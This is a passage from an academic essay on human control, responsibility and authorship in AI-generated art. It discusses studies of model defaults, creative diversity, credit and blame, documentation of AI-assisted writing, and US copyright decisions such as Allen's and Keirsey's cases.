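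Cao calls the revised condition dynamic-reflexive tracking and divides it into four parts. Diachronic reason formation means that reasons can form and change in response to new material, and are not tied to the first prompt or to past preferences. Reflective uptake means that the person evaluates these changes and accepts, rejects or reinterprets them, instead of passively absorbing what the system produces. Trajectory efficacy means that the changed reasons alter later choices and the direction of the work. The fourth part, contestability and redirection, means that rejecting an output affects what comes next, and that the person can start in a direction the system has not offered. Cao does not consider the four parts together sufficient for authorship.

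The power to redirect goes beyond what others have called full control. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) calls control limited if a writer can only choose among continuations the AI proposes, and full if the writer can remove or alter the AI's contributions. Under Cao's conditions, a writer who deletes all the proposed continuations must also be able to begin a new one and have the system continue it.

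### A cat in boots

Cao describes a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The picture matches the request, so the system seems to have tracked her reasons perfectly. Suppose the cat stands upright and has large eyes and polished leather boots. She can generate twenty more and pick the best, but all twenty are charming, and she never decided that the cat should be charming. Cao worries that the model's default style and the interface determine which directions are easy to take. A person can then make many choices while her reasons have no effect outside those limits and the defaults gradually shape her taste.

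The limits are not a problem if she only wanted a card for a shoe shop's sale, but they matter once she has a reason to cross them. Looking at the twentieth charming cat, she might realise that her story is about a poor family, so the cat should be thin and its boots far too big. If the next pictures and later ones all show a thin cat in huge boots, her new reason has changed the course of the work. If the cat is plump again as soon as she changes the background, she has rejected one picture but has not changed the course of the work.

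Personalisation could narrow her choices further. Cao describes a loop in which a system uses a person's past choices to predict what they will like, produces similar pictures, and counts their acceptance of those pictures as further evidence of their taste. The system's data may show that she has liked blue in the past, but not whether she has a reason to use it in this picture.

Such a loop can produce false evidence of a preference. Suppose a program makes eight of every ten pictures blue because she once chose a few blue ones, but she no longer cares about colour. She will still pick blue about 80 per cent of the time, which looks like a strong preference. A program that compared her choices with what it had offered her would find no preference. Cao presents the loop as a risk rather than a measured effect, and accepts that personalisation can help people express themselves if it leaves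 room for surprise and redirection. Kuilman also wants designers to build in ways for people to contest a system, because widely adopted technology becomes hard to change.

### Default pictures and similar stories

There is better evidence that models have defaults. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), quite different prompts led to the same picture of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. This happened when the prompts were ambiguous or the model did not recognise them. Adding a style changed the look of the picture but not the motif. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows three pictures of marriage generated by GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model, in which rings and hearts recur. Another model's pictures show that marriage can be depicted differently.

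Some defaults result from developers' efforts to please people. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked image models for deliberately unattractive pictures and often got conventionally beautiful ones. They attribute this to reward models, programs that score pictures by general taste and are used to fine-tune image generators. When a prompt called for a badly lit, noisy picture, one reward model gave 0.17 to a picture that fitted the description and 11.56 to a conventional picture that did not. It gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures score between 10 and 15. Its developers had trained it only on pairs of pictures about which the human judges strongly agreed, which removed most traces of unusual taste. Guo and colleagues argue that users end up adapting to the model's taste, which they call "reversed alignment", but their experiments did not test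 users.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model make a picture and another describe it, then used the description as the next prompt, with no person involved. After 100 rounds, 700 runs had converged on about a dozen motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red interior. The experiment shows where defaults can lead when nobody rejects an image, but it doesn't show how far they would lead an artist, and the models are now old.

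Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measured what happens with people involved. Asked why stars might be disappearing one by one, people working alone suggested aliens draining their energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter or something like it. If a share x of the population uses the AI, the average difference between two people's answers is

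D(x) = (1 − x)²·D₀ + x²·D₁ + 2x(1 − x)·D₀₁

D₀ is the average difference between two answers written without the AI, D₁ between two written with it, and D₀₁ between one of each. Each weight is the probability of drawing that kind of pair. As x rose, quality generally improved and diversity fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's answer. When they edited its draft, or wrote a draft for it to finish, the answers stayed more diverse, though less so than those of people working alone. More detailed interaction and a more varied AI reduced the loss of diversity.

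Similar results count against tracking only if people had different reasons and the results failed to reflect them. If a hundred poets all decide to write sonnets, the similarity does not prove a loss of control. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) varied people's reasons by rewarding some for originality and others for quality. In the study, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI's first drafts were much alike, and many of the stories began with something like "I woke up". People's final texts differed greatly from these drafts, but in 19 of 28 comparisons they were still significantly more similar to one another than texts written without AI.

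Among people who had the assistant, rewarding originality made the camera pitches clearly more varied, but the difference for the stories was not statistically significant. Some of the similarity in such experiments may therefore come from people having no reason to be different. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) adds that AI tools may standardise how people express and assemble their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. For an illustrator, however, how she expresses something may matter most.

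### The same workshop, reached twice

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of her late father at a cluttered bench in his workshop, under a strip light. She generates ten pictures, one after another. There are two versions of this story, and in both the tenth picture shows an empty workshop with an apron on a hook, an unfinished chair and hazy evening light.

In version A, her father's face is wrong in the first three pictures. He is missing from the fourth, and his apron hangs where he should be. She had meant to show him at work, but she now sees that the picture is about his absence, so she removes him from the prompt. She rejects the fifth because steam rises from a cup, as if he had just stepped out. She rejects the sixth because the tools are as tidy as in a museum, and asks for a half-made chair. Nobody would have left the strip light on, so she asks for evening. She spends the remaining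 rounds removing a cat, a sunbeam on the apron and a framed portrait that makes his absence too obvious.

In version B, the first picture has hazy golden light. She asks for the strip light again, gets more haze, and gives up because the haze looks good. Her father is missing from the fourth picture, and she doesn't put him back because his face was always wrong. After that she types "more atmospheric" or asks for another attempt, and keeps whichever picture looks more finished. When a friend admires the tenth, she says it is about absence, and she believes it.

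The final picture, the number of rounds and her explanation are the same in both versions, so the pictures she turned down are more informative. In version A, most of them suggest that her father is still nearby or push the viewer toward a particular feeling. In version B, they are just less polished than the final one. Notes she made before seeing each new result would also help, because she could not yet have fitted them to the outcome.

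Jo and Raghavan recorded this kind of history for text by saving each participant's work every five seconds. They also calculated an adoption score:

adoption = word sequences that came from the AI / all word sequences in the final text

A sequence the participant had already typed in the prompt did not count as the AI's. The score shows where the words came from, but not why the participant kept them. In version A, for example, the illustrator had an excellent reason for keeping an apron she had never asked for. *PromptMap* (2025) likewise logged when users branched out and when they narrowed their search. Three of them stopped because they thought the model could do no better, but the log would look much the same if they had stopped because they were delighted with the result.

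A more direct test would be to switch models after the fourth round. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that software can tell the pictures of four open models apart. Typical words in automatic descriptions of their styles include "hazy", "dusty" and "dreamy" for Hunyuan-Image, and "dark", "green" and "moody" for Qwen-Image. If the illustrator moved from Hunyuan-Image to Qwen-Image, she should still reject the steaming cup and insist on the unfinished chair in version A, but in version B she would probably end up with a dark green workshop and be just as pleased.

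The switch to another model has to come after the apron appears, because that model might never have produced the apron, and Cao allows a reason to begin with a lucky accident. The test may also give a mixed result. If the light turned green in version A too and she did not mind, her reasons controlled what the workshop contained, but the model's default largely determined its mood.

### Questions for the artist and controls for the software

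Cao offers artists a simpler aid, fourteen questions adapted from those investors ask company founders. "Can you pivot?" becomes a question about whether the artist can think of a direction that the system did not offer. Others are about what AI output changed the artist's mind, what she would reject even if it were visually impressive, and whether another person with a similar prompt would get almost the same work. Cao has not tested the questions as a measure of control and warns against using them as a test of authorship, since a good artist may be unable to explain her choices and an articulate person may explain choices she did not control. In version B, the illustrator could sincerely say that the apron changed her mind.

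Cao proposes these questions because most existing research is about how to operate the software. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* and identified twelve design strategies for control. They define control as the practical means of carrying out an intention, and agency as intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal. None of the twelve strategies was made for Cao's conditions, but several could serve them.

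| Stage | Strategies | How they might serve Cao's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Guided input; memory of context; transparency | Memory can help a new reason persist, or lock in an old taste |
| Action | Several ways to interact, such as sketching; division of roles; focusing on selected parts | A sketch can open a direction that is hard to put into words |
| Output | Editing and intervening; help that adapts to the user; showing step-by-step reasoning | Editing lets a changed reason alter the work at once |
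| Feedback | Showing confidence; explaining results; repeated rounds of feedback | Explanations can reveal which choices the system made |

The illustrator in version B could have all twelve and still drift. Software could make drift easier to notice, for instance by showing her what the model produces from a nearly empty prompt and how close her picture has come to it. But a picture far from this default would not prove that she had a reason for the difference, since a few random words in the prompt might also cause it.

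### Clay, coins and old habits

Materials have always influenced artists. A guitar makes some chords easier to play than others. Cao accepts that no artist's reasons form in isolation and asks only that artists be able to question, revise or reject outside influences. In *Material for Thought*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) compare a person working with generative AI to a potter working with clay, but they also think that generative AI actively tends towards convergence, so the person has to disrupt it. Clay sags in much the same way for everyone, but it doesn't push work towards what most buyers like, as a reward model does. This is a good reason to insist on the power to redirect a model, but not to distrust every idea that comes from one.

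Chance methods are a harder case because the artist gives up some control on purpose. A composer who lets coins decide every note commits to keeping even the notes she dislikes. She can still satisfy Cao's conditions, since her reason for using coins shapes the whole piece and she could stop tossing them. Kreminski and Chung compare a similar choice, handing a question back to Patchwork, to riding a horse with loose reins, where the rider lets the horse find its way but can still pull the reins.

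The illustrator in version B might say that she, too, left the light to chance. That would be more convincing if she had decided to do so before the haze appeared. She would also need to know that a model favors some outcomes over others. In the loops that Hintze and colleagues ran, the same few motifs kept returning even though the random element changed from run to run.

People also invent reasons afterwards. Cao replies that a reason counts only if it made a difference to what the person did during the work. This rules out the illustrator's explanation in version B but is unclear about reasons that arrive at the end. Suppose the finished picture of the empty workshop had appeared by luck in the tenth round, and she had recognised at once what it was about and stopped. Her new reason affected only her decision to stop. If that is not enough, the reason of a photographer who comes across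 a scene and presses the shutter once may not count either. It seems better to count the decision, provided that she would otherwise have gone on, because her reason then controlled which picture she kept, though not how it was made.

The conditions may also hold people who use AI to a higher standard than other artists. A painter who has made the same kind of sunset for thirty years, as her teacher did, may never have examined her reasons, yet the sunsets are hers. Cao does not require artists to put their reasons into words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" is enough if it consistently guides what the artist rejects and changes and remains open to later reflection. Many painters would meet that standard. But a painter who had simply absorbed her teacher's taste would fail the test of reflective uptake, just like the illustrator in version B, even though few people would deny that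 the sunsets were her work.

The two women differ in how much the result depended on them. The painter would have painted a different sunset if she had had different habits, while almost anyone who typed "more atmospheric" might have ended up with much the same workshop. Cao's test of whether another person would get nearly the same work captures this difference, and a person can pass it without any reflection. Reflective uptake therefore seems more useful for judging how much creative credit someone deserves than for deciding whether the work is theirs.

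## Tracing a generated work back to an answerable person

Somebody has to answer for the workshop picture if it turns out to be a close copy of another artist's, even if nobody can settle whether it is the illustrator's own work. The tracing condition requires one person who understands both the system and their responsibility for it. That person is hard to find for a generated picture because the picture depends on the user, the company that trained the model, the platform that offers it as a product, and the people whose pictures the company used for training.

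### *Edmond de Belamy* and a copied fox

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind", but Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, list many people who contributed to it. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, selected, printed, marketed and sold the picture, and kept all the money. Renaissance masters had painted the training pictures. Ian Goodfellow had invented the type of network, and three other researchers had developed the version that produced the portrait. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had published code for making such pictures, and Obvious apparently changed that code very little.

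These people are connected to the portrait in different ways. Causal provenance concerns which inputs led to a work. Understanding concerns who knew what the system could do and what its use might lead to. Answerability concerns who can justify the work, correct it or withdraw it. The Renaissance painters are part of the portrait's provenance but cannot answer for it. Barrat presumably understood the code very well but could not stop the sale, whereas Obvious could have, even if its members understood little about the system.

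Provenance is easy to establish for the prompt, seed, settings and model version, as long as the illustrator of the hospital's fox keeps a note of them. The training pictures are much harder to trace, because they affect the fox only through the weights, θ, which depend on the whole training set D. To measure what one training picture d contributed, someone would have to train the model again without it and compare

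G(z, c, θ(D)) with G(z, c, θ(D without d)).

Removing a single training picture would, in most cases, probably leave a generated picture of a fox almost unchanged, but without the whole collection there would be no fox. A near copy is an exception, since removing the original could change the result a great deal. Cao describes the abilities of such models as built on collective human work, which fits the usual case better than a list of contributors would. Cao also points out that users can call on these abilities but do not command them, and may lose them if they lose access to the platform.

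If the fox does turn out to be a near copy, the parties are placed as follows.

| Party | Contribution to the fox | Best placed to understand | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Prompt, seed and selection | What the picture is for | Explain her choices or replace the picture |
| Model maker | Choice of training data, and training | How often the model copies | Retrain the model |
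| Platform | Filters and any rewriting of prompts | How its product changes requests | Block such pictures or switch models |
| Artist whose work the model copied | One of the training pictures | Which parts are copied | Complain |

The illustrator can satisfy the tracing condition if the model's maker tells her how often it copies and she takes that seriously. The artist whose work was copied could prove exactly where the fox came from and still be unable to remove it from the wall.

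### Describing the AI as a tool or an artist

Epstein and colleagues used an invented case to test how the public divides credit and responsibility. People upload photographs to a website, and a technologist writes software that blends the photographs into ghostly figures. An artist uses the software to add a ghost to a news picture, and a curator selects the result and takes it to auction. The picture either sells for $400,000 or leads to a $400,000 fine for copyright infringement. Online participants rated everyone's responsibility, including the software's, from 1 to 7 and divided the $400,000 among the humans.

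In an initial study of 127 people, those who saw the software as more humanlike than the median gave it a responsibility rating of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03. This was only a correlation, so the researchers then varied how they described the AI to 320 new participants. Some read about a tool that carried out the artist's commands, and others about an AI artist that acted independently. Describing the AI as an agent lowered the artist's responsibility and raised the technologist's, each by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, based on the reported statistics. It also moved money from the artist to the technologist. Overall, participants still held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the people who had supplied the photographs. They ranked curation above writing the software, although Akten did not count curation as creation.

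Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the AI's behaviour and the language together, so the result does not prove that wording alone shifts credit. The artist planned the picture in the tool version, while the AI made more of the decisions in the other, so it was reasonable to give the artist less responsibility in that version. With *Edmond de Belamy*, by contrast, the members of Obvious had done the same work whatever Christie's wrote about it.

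### Full blame and partial credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that users of language models can deserve full blame for bad results but only partial credit for good ones. They reason that carelessness is enough for blame, whereas credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who submits a chatbot's essay deserves little praise if it is brilliant, but can be entirely at fault if it contains a libel. This is a philosophical argument about what people deserve, not evidence of what the public believes.

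Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who produces a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, then skims the post and publishes it. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the change compared with writing without AI, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences. A programming error spoiled this comparison for Singapore.

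| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one even when Robin had used no AI, so that gap alone is not evidence of an effect of AI. The two ratings also used different scales. The effects of using a standard model are better evidence for the asymmetry, because using one reduced credit in all three countries but did not reliably reduce blame in any of them, and it increased blame in the United Kingdom.

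Personalisation restored much of the lost credit, though perhaps not all, since all three estimates are still below zero. Yet Robin skims the post just as quickly in every version. Participants who explained their ratings often mentioned the earlier writing used to train the model. They were therefore rewarding past work rather than greater control over this post. The bookseller who fine-tunes a model on her ink drawings might likewise get more credit for generated herons she has hardly looked at. We can learn little about careful users from the experiment, because it didn't include any.

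Writers may be less willing to accept blame than onlookers are to assign it. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people who had AI generate content for them were less willing to take responsibility if critics faulted the final text for deception, plagiarism, invasion of privacy or discrimination. If such attitudes carry over to real publications, an author may not feel answerable for a text even when everyone else holds them answerable.

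Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2025), asked whether it matters if an author's help comes from an AI or a human. Their 602 participants read about an author who received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel from one or the other. The more help the author received, the less participants regarded them as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it, whether the helper was a human or an AI. But participants attributed more authorship, creatorship and responsibility to a human helper than to an AI that had done the same work. So when an AI helps, less of the credit that the author loses goes to the helper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the result an achievement gap, meaning a good outcome for which no person can claim the credit.

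Participants in this study held writers less responsible when they had help, whereas help did not reduce blame in Earp's study. The two results are compatible if people thought of responsibility for a harmless novel as a kind of credit. Participants also considered it more important to disclose human help than AI help, perhaps because a hidden ghostwriter, unlike a program, misses out on recognition.

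### A record of how a philosophy paper came about

If credit depends on what a person contributed, they need a way to show it. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, proposes a detailed record for philosophers who write with AI. He argues that readers could once infer from a philosopher's prose that somebody had thought the problem through, but a language model can now produce the citations, objections and replies without anyone having done so.

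One could object that readers should judge an argument only by whether it is sound, however it was produced. Loi replies that philosophers have never agreed on this. For some, in a tradition he traces from Socrates to Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, philosophy consists partly in how the thinker engages with the question. A record of how a paper was produced would let each group judge it by its own standards. It would also be more informative than the usual disclosure that an author "consulted" AI tools, which could mean almost anything.

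The record has five elements:

1. The declaration (SP-1) states which models the author used, and for what.
2. The navigation document (SP-2) is an index that links each section of the paper to the materials behind it.
3. The documentation account (SP-3) contains the author's case that the record is adequate, and admits where it falls short.
4. The process documentation (SP-4) lists each substantive revision, with the old text, the new text, the model and session it came from, and the reason for the change. It also contains the prompt logs and notes on how exploratory exchanges led to settled claims.
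5. The development records (SP-5) hold the instructions that constrained each section before drafting began, and the lessons drawn from successive revisions.

Tracing a generated work back to an answerable person depends mostly on the documentation account. It has to show that readers can find where human judgment operated, follow how the ideas developed, and have reasonable grounds to believe that the author understood and endorsed the result. Loi asks for reasonable grounds rather than proof, and corrections to the AI's drafts would be one such ground.

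He applied the scheme to the paper itself, which he wrote with six models. He concedes that nobody could reconstruct such a record afterwards and that keeping it depends on AI. Under his direction, the models summarised the sessions and drafted the revision log and the instructions for each section. The summaries had to come from the session records, because an account written from memory tends to be tidier than the work was. The raw conversations are not in the public archive, but he offers them on request.

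### Whether a complete log proves understanding

A model that can draft a log can also invent one. Loi anticipates fake records with just the right number of human corrections, and relies on the variety of readers to expose them. One reader will look for errors that the author caught, another for signs that the questions were the author's own, and a third for an ingenious method, so a fake designed for one should fail to convince the others. This would stop someone who plans for only one kind of reader, but not someone who has a model invent an entire history, including errors, questions and methods, because all three readers rely on the same archive. Original transcripts stored by an independent party would be harder to fake than summaries, but Loi's archive leaves out the transcripts.

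Even an honest and complete log doesn't prove understanding. It records what the author did, whereas understanding is the ability to answer questions that may never have come up. Suppose a model proposes a change, gives a good reason for it, and the author clicks "accept". The log contains a good reason, but the author may not have been able to think of it or defend it. Instructions written before drafting, like the notes the illustrator makes before she sees a result, are better evidence, though less so if a model drafted them too.

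Loi gives an example from his own paper. He approved a reading of Sartre that seemed sound to him, but he does not know Sartre's work well enough to defend it against specialists. He leaves open how much understanding an author needs. He also notes that he has tried the framework on only one paper and that no one else has evaluated the result.

A log is more useful for disproving an author's understanding than for confirming it. If an author approved a rewritten chapter 40 seconds after receiving it, no account in the documentation can make up for that. To confirm understanding, somebody has to question the author without the model's help, for instance by asking which conclusions would still hold if a certain premise were false. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest more oral examinations as one way for universities to respond to chatbots. Such an examination cannot establish who first had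 an idea, but that hardly matters for answerability, because an author who understands the argument by publication can defend it from then on.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that an AI cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) agrees that AIs are not answerable, but argues that scientific authorship does not require answerability. The official norm is still that it does. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a set of recommendations from medical journal editors, expects every named member of a large research group to be able to take public responsibility for the work. But under the same rule they should also have "full confidence" in what their colleagues did, and a chemist can have that confidence in the group's statistician without being able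 to defend the statistics.

Levy's position would change who may call themselves an author, but someone would still have to answer for the work. The hospital could make its art director answerable for every picture on its walls, including those she did not help make.

### Behaviour that only the maker can change

The art director could take down the copied fox but could not stop the model from copying. AlgoSoc's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, sets out three conditions for control beyond the individual output, which Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch propose for governing generative AI. Industrial observability means outsiders can see how the industry fits together, including which consumer products depend on whose computing infrastructure. Public inspectability means they can examine a system's technical basis, especially the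 underlying model. Technical modifiability is the extent to which that model can be changed, for example to add a digital watermark to its outputs.

All three conditions are matters of degree, and Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch argue that they work only in combination. Observing the industry achieves little if nobody can inspect or modify the models. The conditions roughly match the distinctions made for the fox. Observability helps to establish provenance, inspectability helps understanding, and modifiability makes correction possible. But they are meant for regulators and researchers. China, for instance, requires providers to file their algorithms for a security assessment, so the government may learn about a model while an illustrator who uses it learns nothing.

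Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, propose that model makers, application developers and users each be accountable for their own contribution. To pass knowledge down to users, makers would supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, which independent auditors would check and developers and users could rely on by contract. This divides the work sensibly, but tracing a work to an answerable person still requires someone downstream to read the documents and have the authority to act on them.

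Percy and d'Avila Garcez also warn against making users responsible without giving them power. They imagine one therapist supervising several chatbots that advise patients. Software alerts the therapist whenever a chatbot produces an output on a list of dangerous ones. The therapist takes the blame if a patient is harmed, but has little influence over the advice. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on whoever is closest to the failure.

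Suppose a hospital wants a screen that generates a new fox for every child. The illustrator writes the prompt and tests it 500 times without getting a frightening picture. She can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the foxes will be frightening. With 40 children a day, that could still mean one frightened child every four days. If the maker then replaces the model, her test results no longer apply to the system in use. Percy and d'Avila Garcez note that makers revise leading models without publishing a schedule, so she may not hear about the change.

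The illustrator is answerable for putting up a screen whose pictures nobody checks, and for leaving it on after a complaint. She can't explain why the new model gives its foxes bared teeth, or prevent it from doing so elsewhere, and only the maker can answer for that. Her position was much stronger with a single picture for the wall, because she could check it before it went up. A user can therefore be answerable for a work that depends on behaviour only the maker can change, as long as the user can recognise that behaviour in time and refuse the result. For the screen, the illustrator could generate a thousand foxes in advance and approve each one. If the hospital insists on live generation, she needs the maker to announce every change and keep the old version running until she has tested the new one.

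## How much control copyright law requires of an author

Courts and copyright offices have had to decide how much control over a generative model makes a person the author of its output, though copyright law does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The hospital's art director can be answerable for the fox on the wall without being its author. Authorship matters to the illustrator because she can stop another hospital from copying the fox if she is legally its author, but not if it has no legal author.

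US copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture he said a computer had created autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains. Thaler claimed no part in generating the picture, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

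### Why prompts are not enough

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. Its reasoning starts from the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. For example, anyone may paint a heron in a flooded street, but a painter owns only her particular way of showing it, such as the bird's pose and the colour of the water.

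The Office compares writing a prompt to commissioning a work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), an organisation conceived a sculpture and an artist designed and made it. A lower court treated the organisation's detailed suggestions as mere ideas. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author, because an author is the person who translates an idea into a fixed expression. But authors do not have to do the physical work themselves. In *Andrien* (1991), a man who had a printer combine a collection of maps was the author, because he had specified the result so closely that only "rote or mechanical transcription" remained.

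An image model adds many details that the prompt does not specify. The Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of terms for lighting and composition. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood", which was also in the prompt. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the model supplied them, along with a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat. Products that rewrite the user's prompt further weaken the connection between the user's words and the picture.

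Effort spent revising prompts does not make the user an author either. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone earns copyright. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the model makes them. It also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors by accepting a result as their own. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that if he walked into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and found one, that would not make him its author.

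### Sketches, arrangements and edits

People can still own part of a generated work. Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses growing out of it, gave the drawing to an image model, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, in 2023, but only for the human drawing still perceptible in it, not for the realistic lips or the shadows. For *Suryast*, another applicant asked an AI app to apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office refused to register it because the output did not clearly show the applicant's own work. Under this rule, the bookseller would own at most what remains visible of her five pencil lines, and they may be too simple for copyright.

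The Office registered Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* before it learned that Midjourney, an image generator, had made the pictures. Kashtanova said they took hundreds or thousands of prompts. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures on each page. It does not cover the individual pictures, so it would not prevent someone from reusing one of them elsewhere.

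Editing a picture region by region can also give the user enough control for copyright. In an example from Midjourney's website, the user marks the trail in a picture of a meadow and has the program replace it with a stream. The Copyright Office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let people control the selection and placement of individual elements. It decides case by case whether they have done enough, and choosing and arranging only two or three elements is generally too little.

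### 624 prompts and 35 edits

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each time it returned four pictures. He chose one, asked for variations on it, chose again, retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. In his complaint against the Copyright Office, quoted by BluPrint, he said he spent 110 hours on the work and learned which instructions Midjourney followed. He applied to register the whole picture as his own. According to the law firm McBrayer, the Office refused in December 2022 and upheld its decision twice in 2023, and Allen sued in September 2024.

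The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives its side of the case. An examiner told Allen that he had added his own creative work to the generated image. The Office was willing to consider registering that contribution if he disclaimed the part Midjourney made, but he declined. He also refused to disclose his prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick.

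The Office therefore could not compare his final prompt with the picture, and relied on evidence of how Midjourney generally behaved. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears had produced four different bunnies, several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture that included a cake. This is good evidence about the software but only indirect evidence about Allen, who may have been better at prompting than most users.

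The Office did register *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on 30 January 2025, after rejecting it in August 2024. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, began with a generated picture of a face made of coloured glass. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) describes how he made roughly 35 edits by inpainting, which means marking an area and having the software generate it again. He chose among several results each time. Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling* attributes the Office's change of decision to a video of Keirsey at work. It also quotes the letter in which the Office found enough human authorship "in the selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". Invoke had not claimed copyright in the individual generated pieces.

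In *Cheese and AI*, Patry (2025) observes that Keirsey's edits took only ten minutes and that one might see little difference between the first picture and the last. Copyright does not reward time, so Keirsey's ten minutes could earn a registration even though Allen's 110 hours did not. The two men also made different kinds of choices. Allen's 624 prompts produced about 2,500 pictures, and choosing one of them, then one of four variations, amounts to about 13 yes-or-no decisions. If Keirsey had four options for each edit, his 35 choices amount to 70 yes-or-no decisions, without counting where he placed the edits. Each edit also left the rest of the picture unchanged, so he could build on his earlier choices.

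This arithmetic leaves out whatever Allen contributed through the wording of his prompts, and it gives careless and careful choices the same weight. The Office does not calculate authorship this way. The two outcomes are also closer than they look, because Keirsey claimed only the arrangement. The Office says Allen could probably have registered his picture too if he had limited his claim.

McBrayer expected a ruling in Allen's case by the third quarter of 2026, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the dispute as open on 7 July. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that the case may provide guidance on how much of a generated work a person can own, but the court could avoid that question. The Office argues that the judge should ask only whether its decision was reasonable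 on the evidence it had, and Allen's refusal to disclaim anything might be enough to decide the case. The Office also argues that even if Allen won, the court could only order it to reconsider his application.

### The argument from unpredictability

The Office's argument can be put in terms of the formula x = G(z, c, θ). It keeps the prompt c fixed and looks at what happens when the noise z changes:

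1. People are authors only of the expression they have determined.
2. If the same prompt produces pictures with different compositions, lighting and colours, the prompt has not determined those features.
3. Midjourney's pictures do differ in this way. One prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers.
4. Choosing one of the pictures adds no expression to it.
5. The person who wrote the prompt and chose the picture is therefore not its author.

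A fixed seed would give the illustrator the same fox every time but no more influence over how it looks, so randomness by itself is not the problem. The U.S. Copyright Office says that the variation only illustrates how much of the expression comes from the model. Similarly, if a model drew the same cat whatever the seed, that consistency would not make the cat the user's work. To find out whether the user controlled it, we would have to change the request and see whether the cat changed accordingly, as the tracking condition requires.

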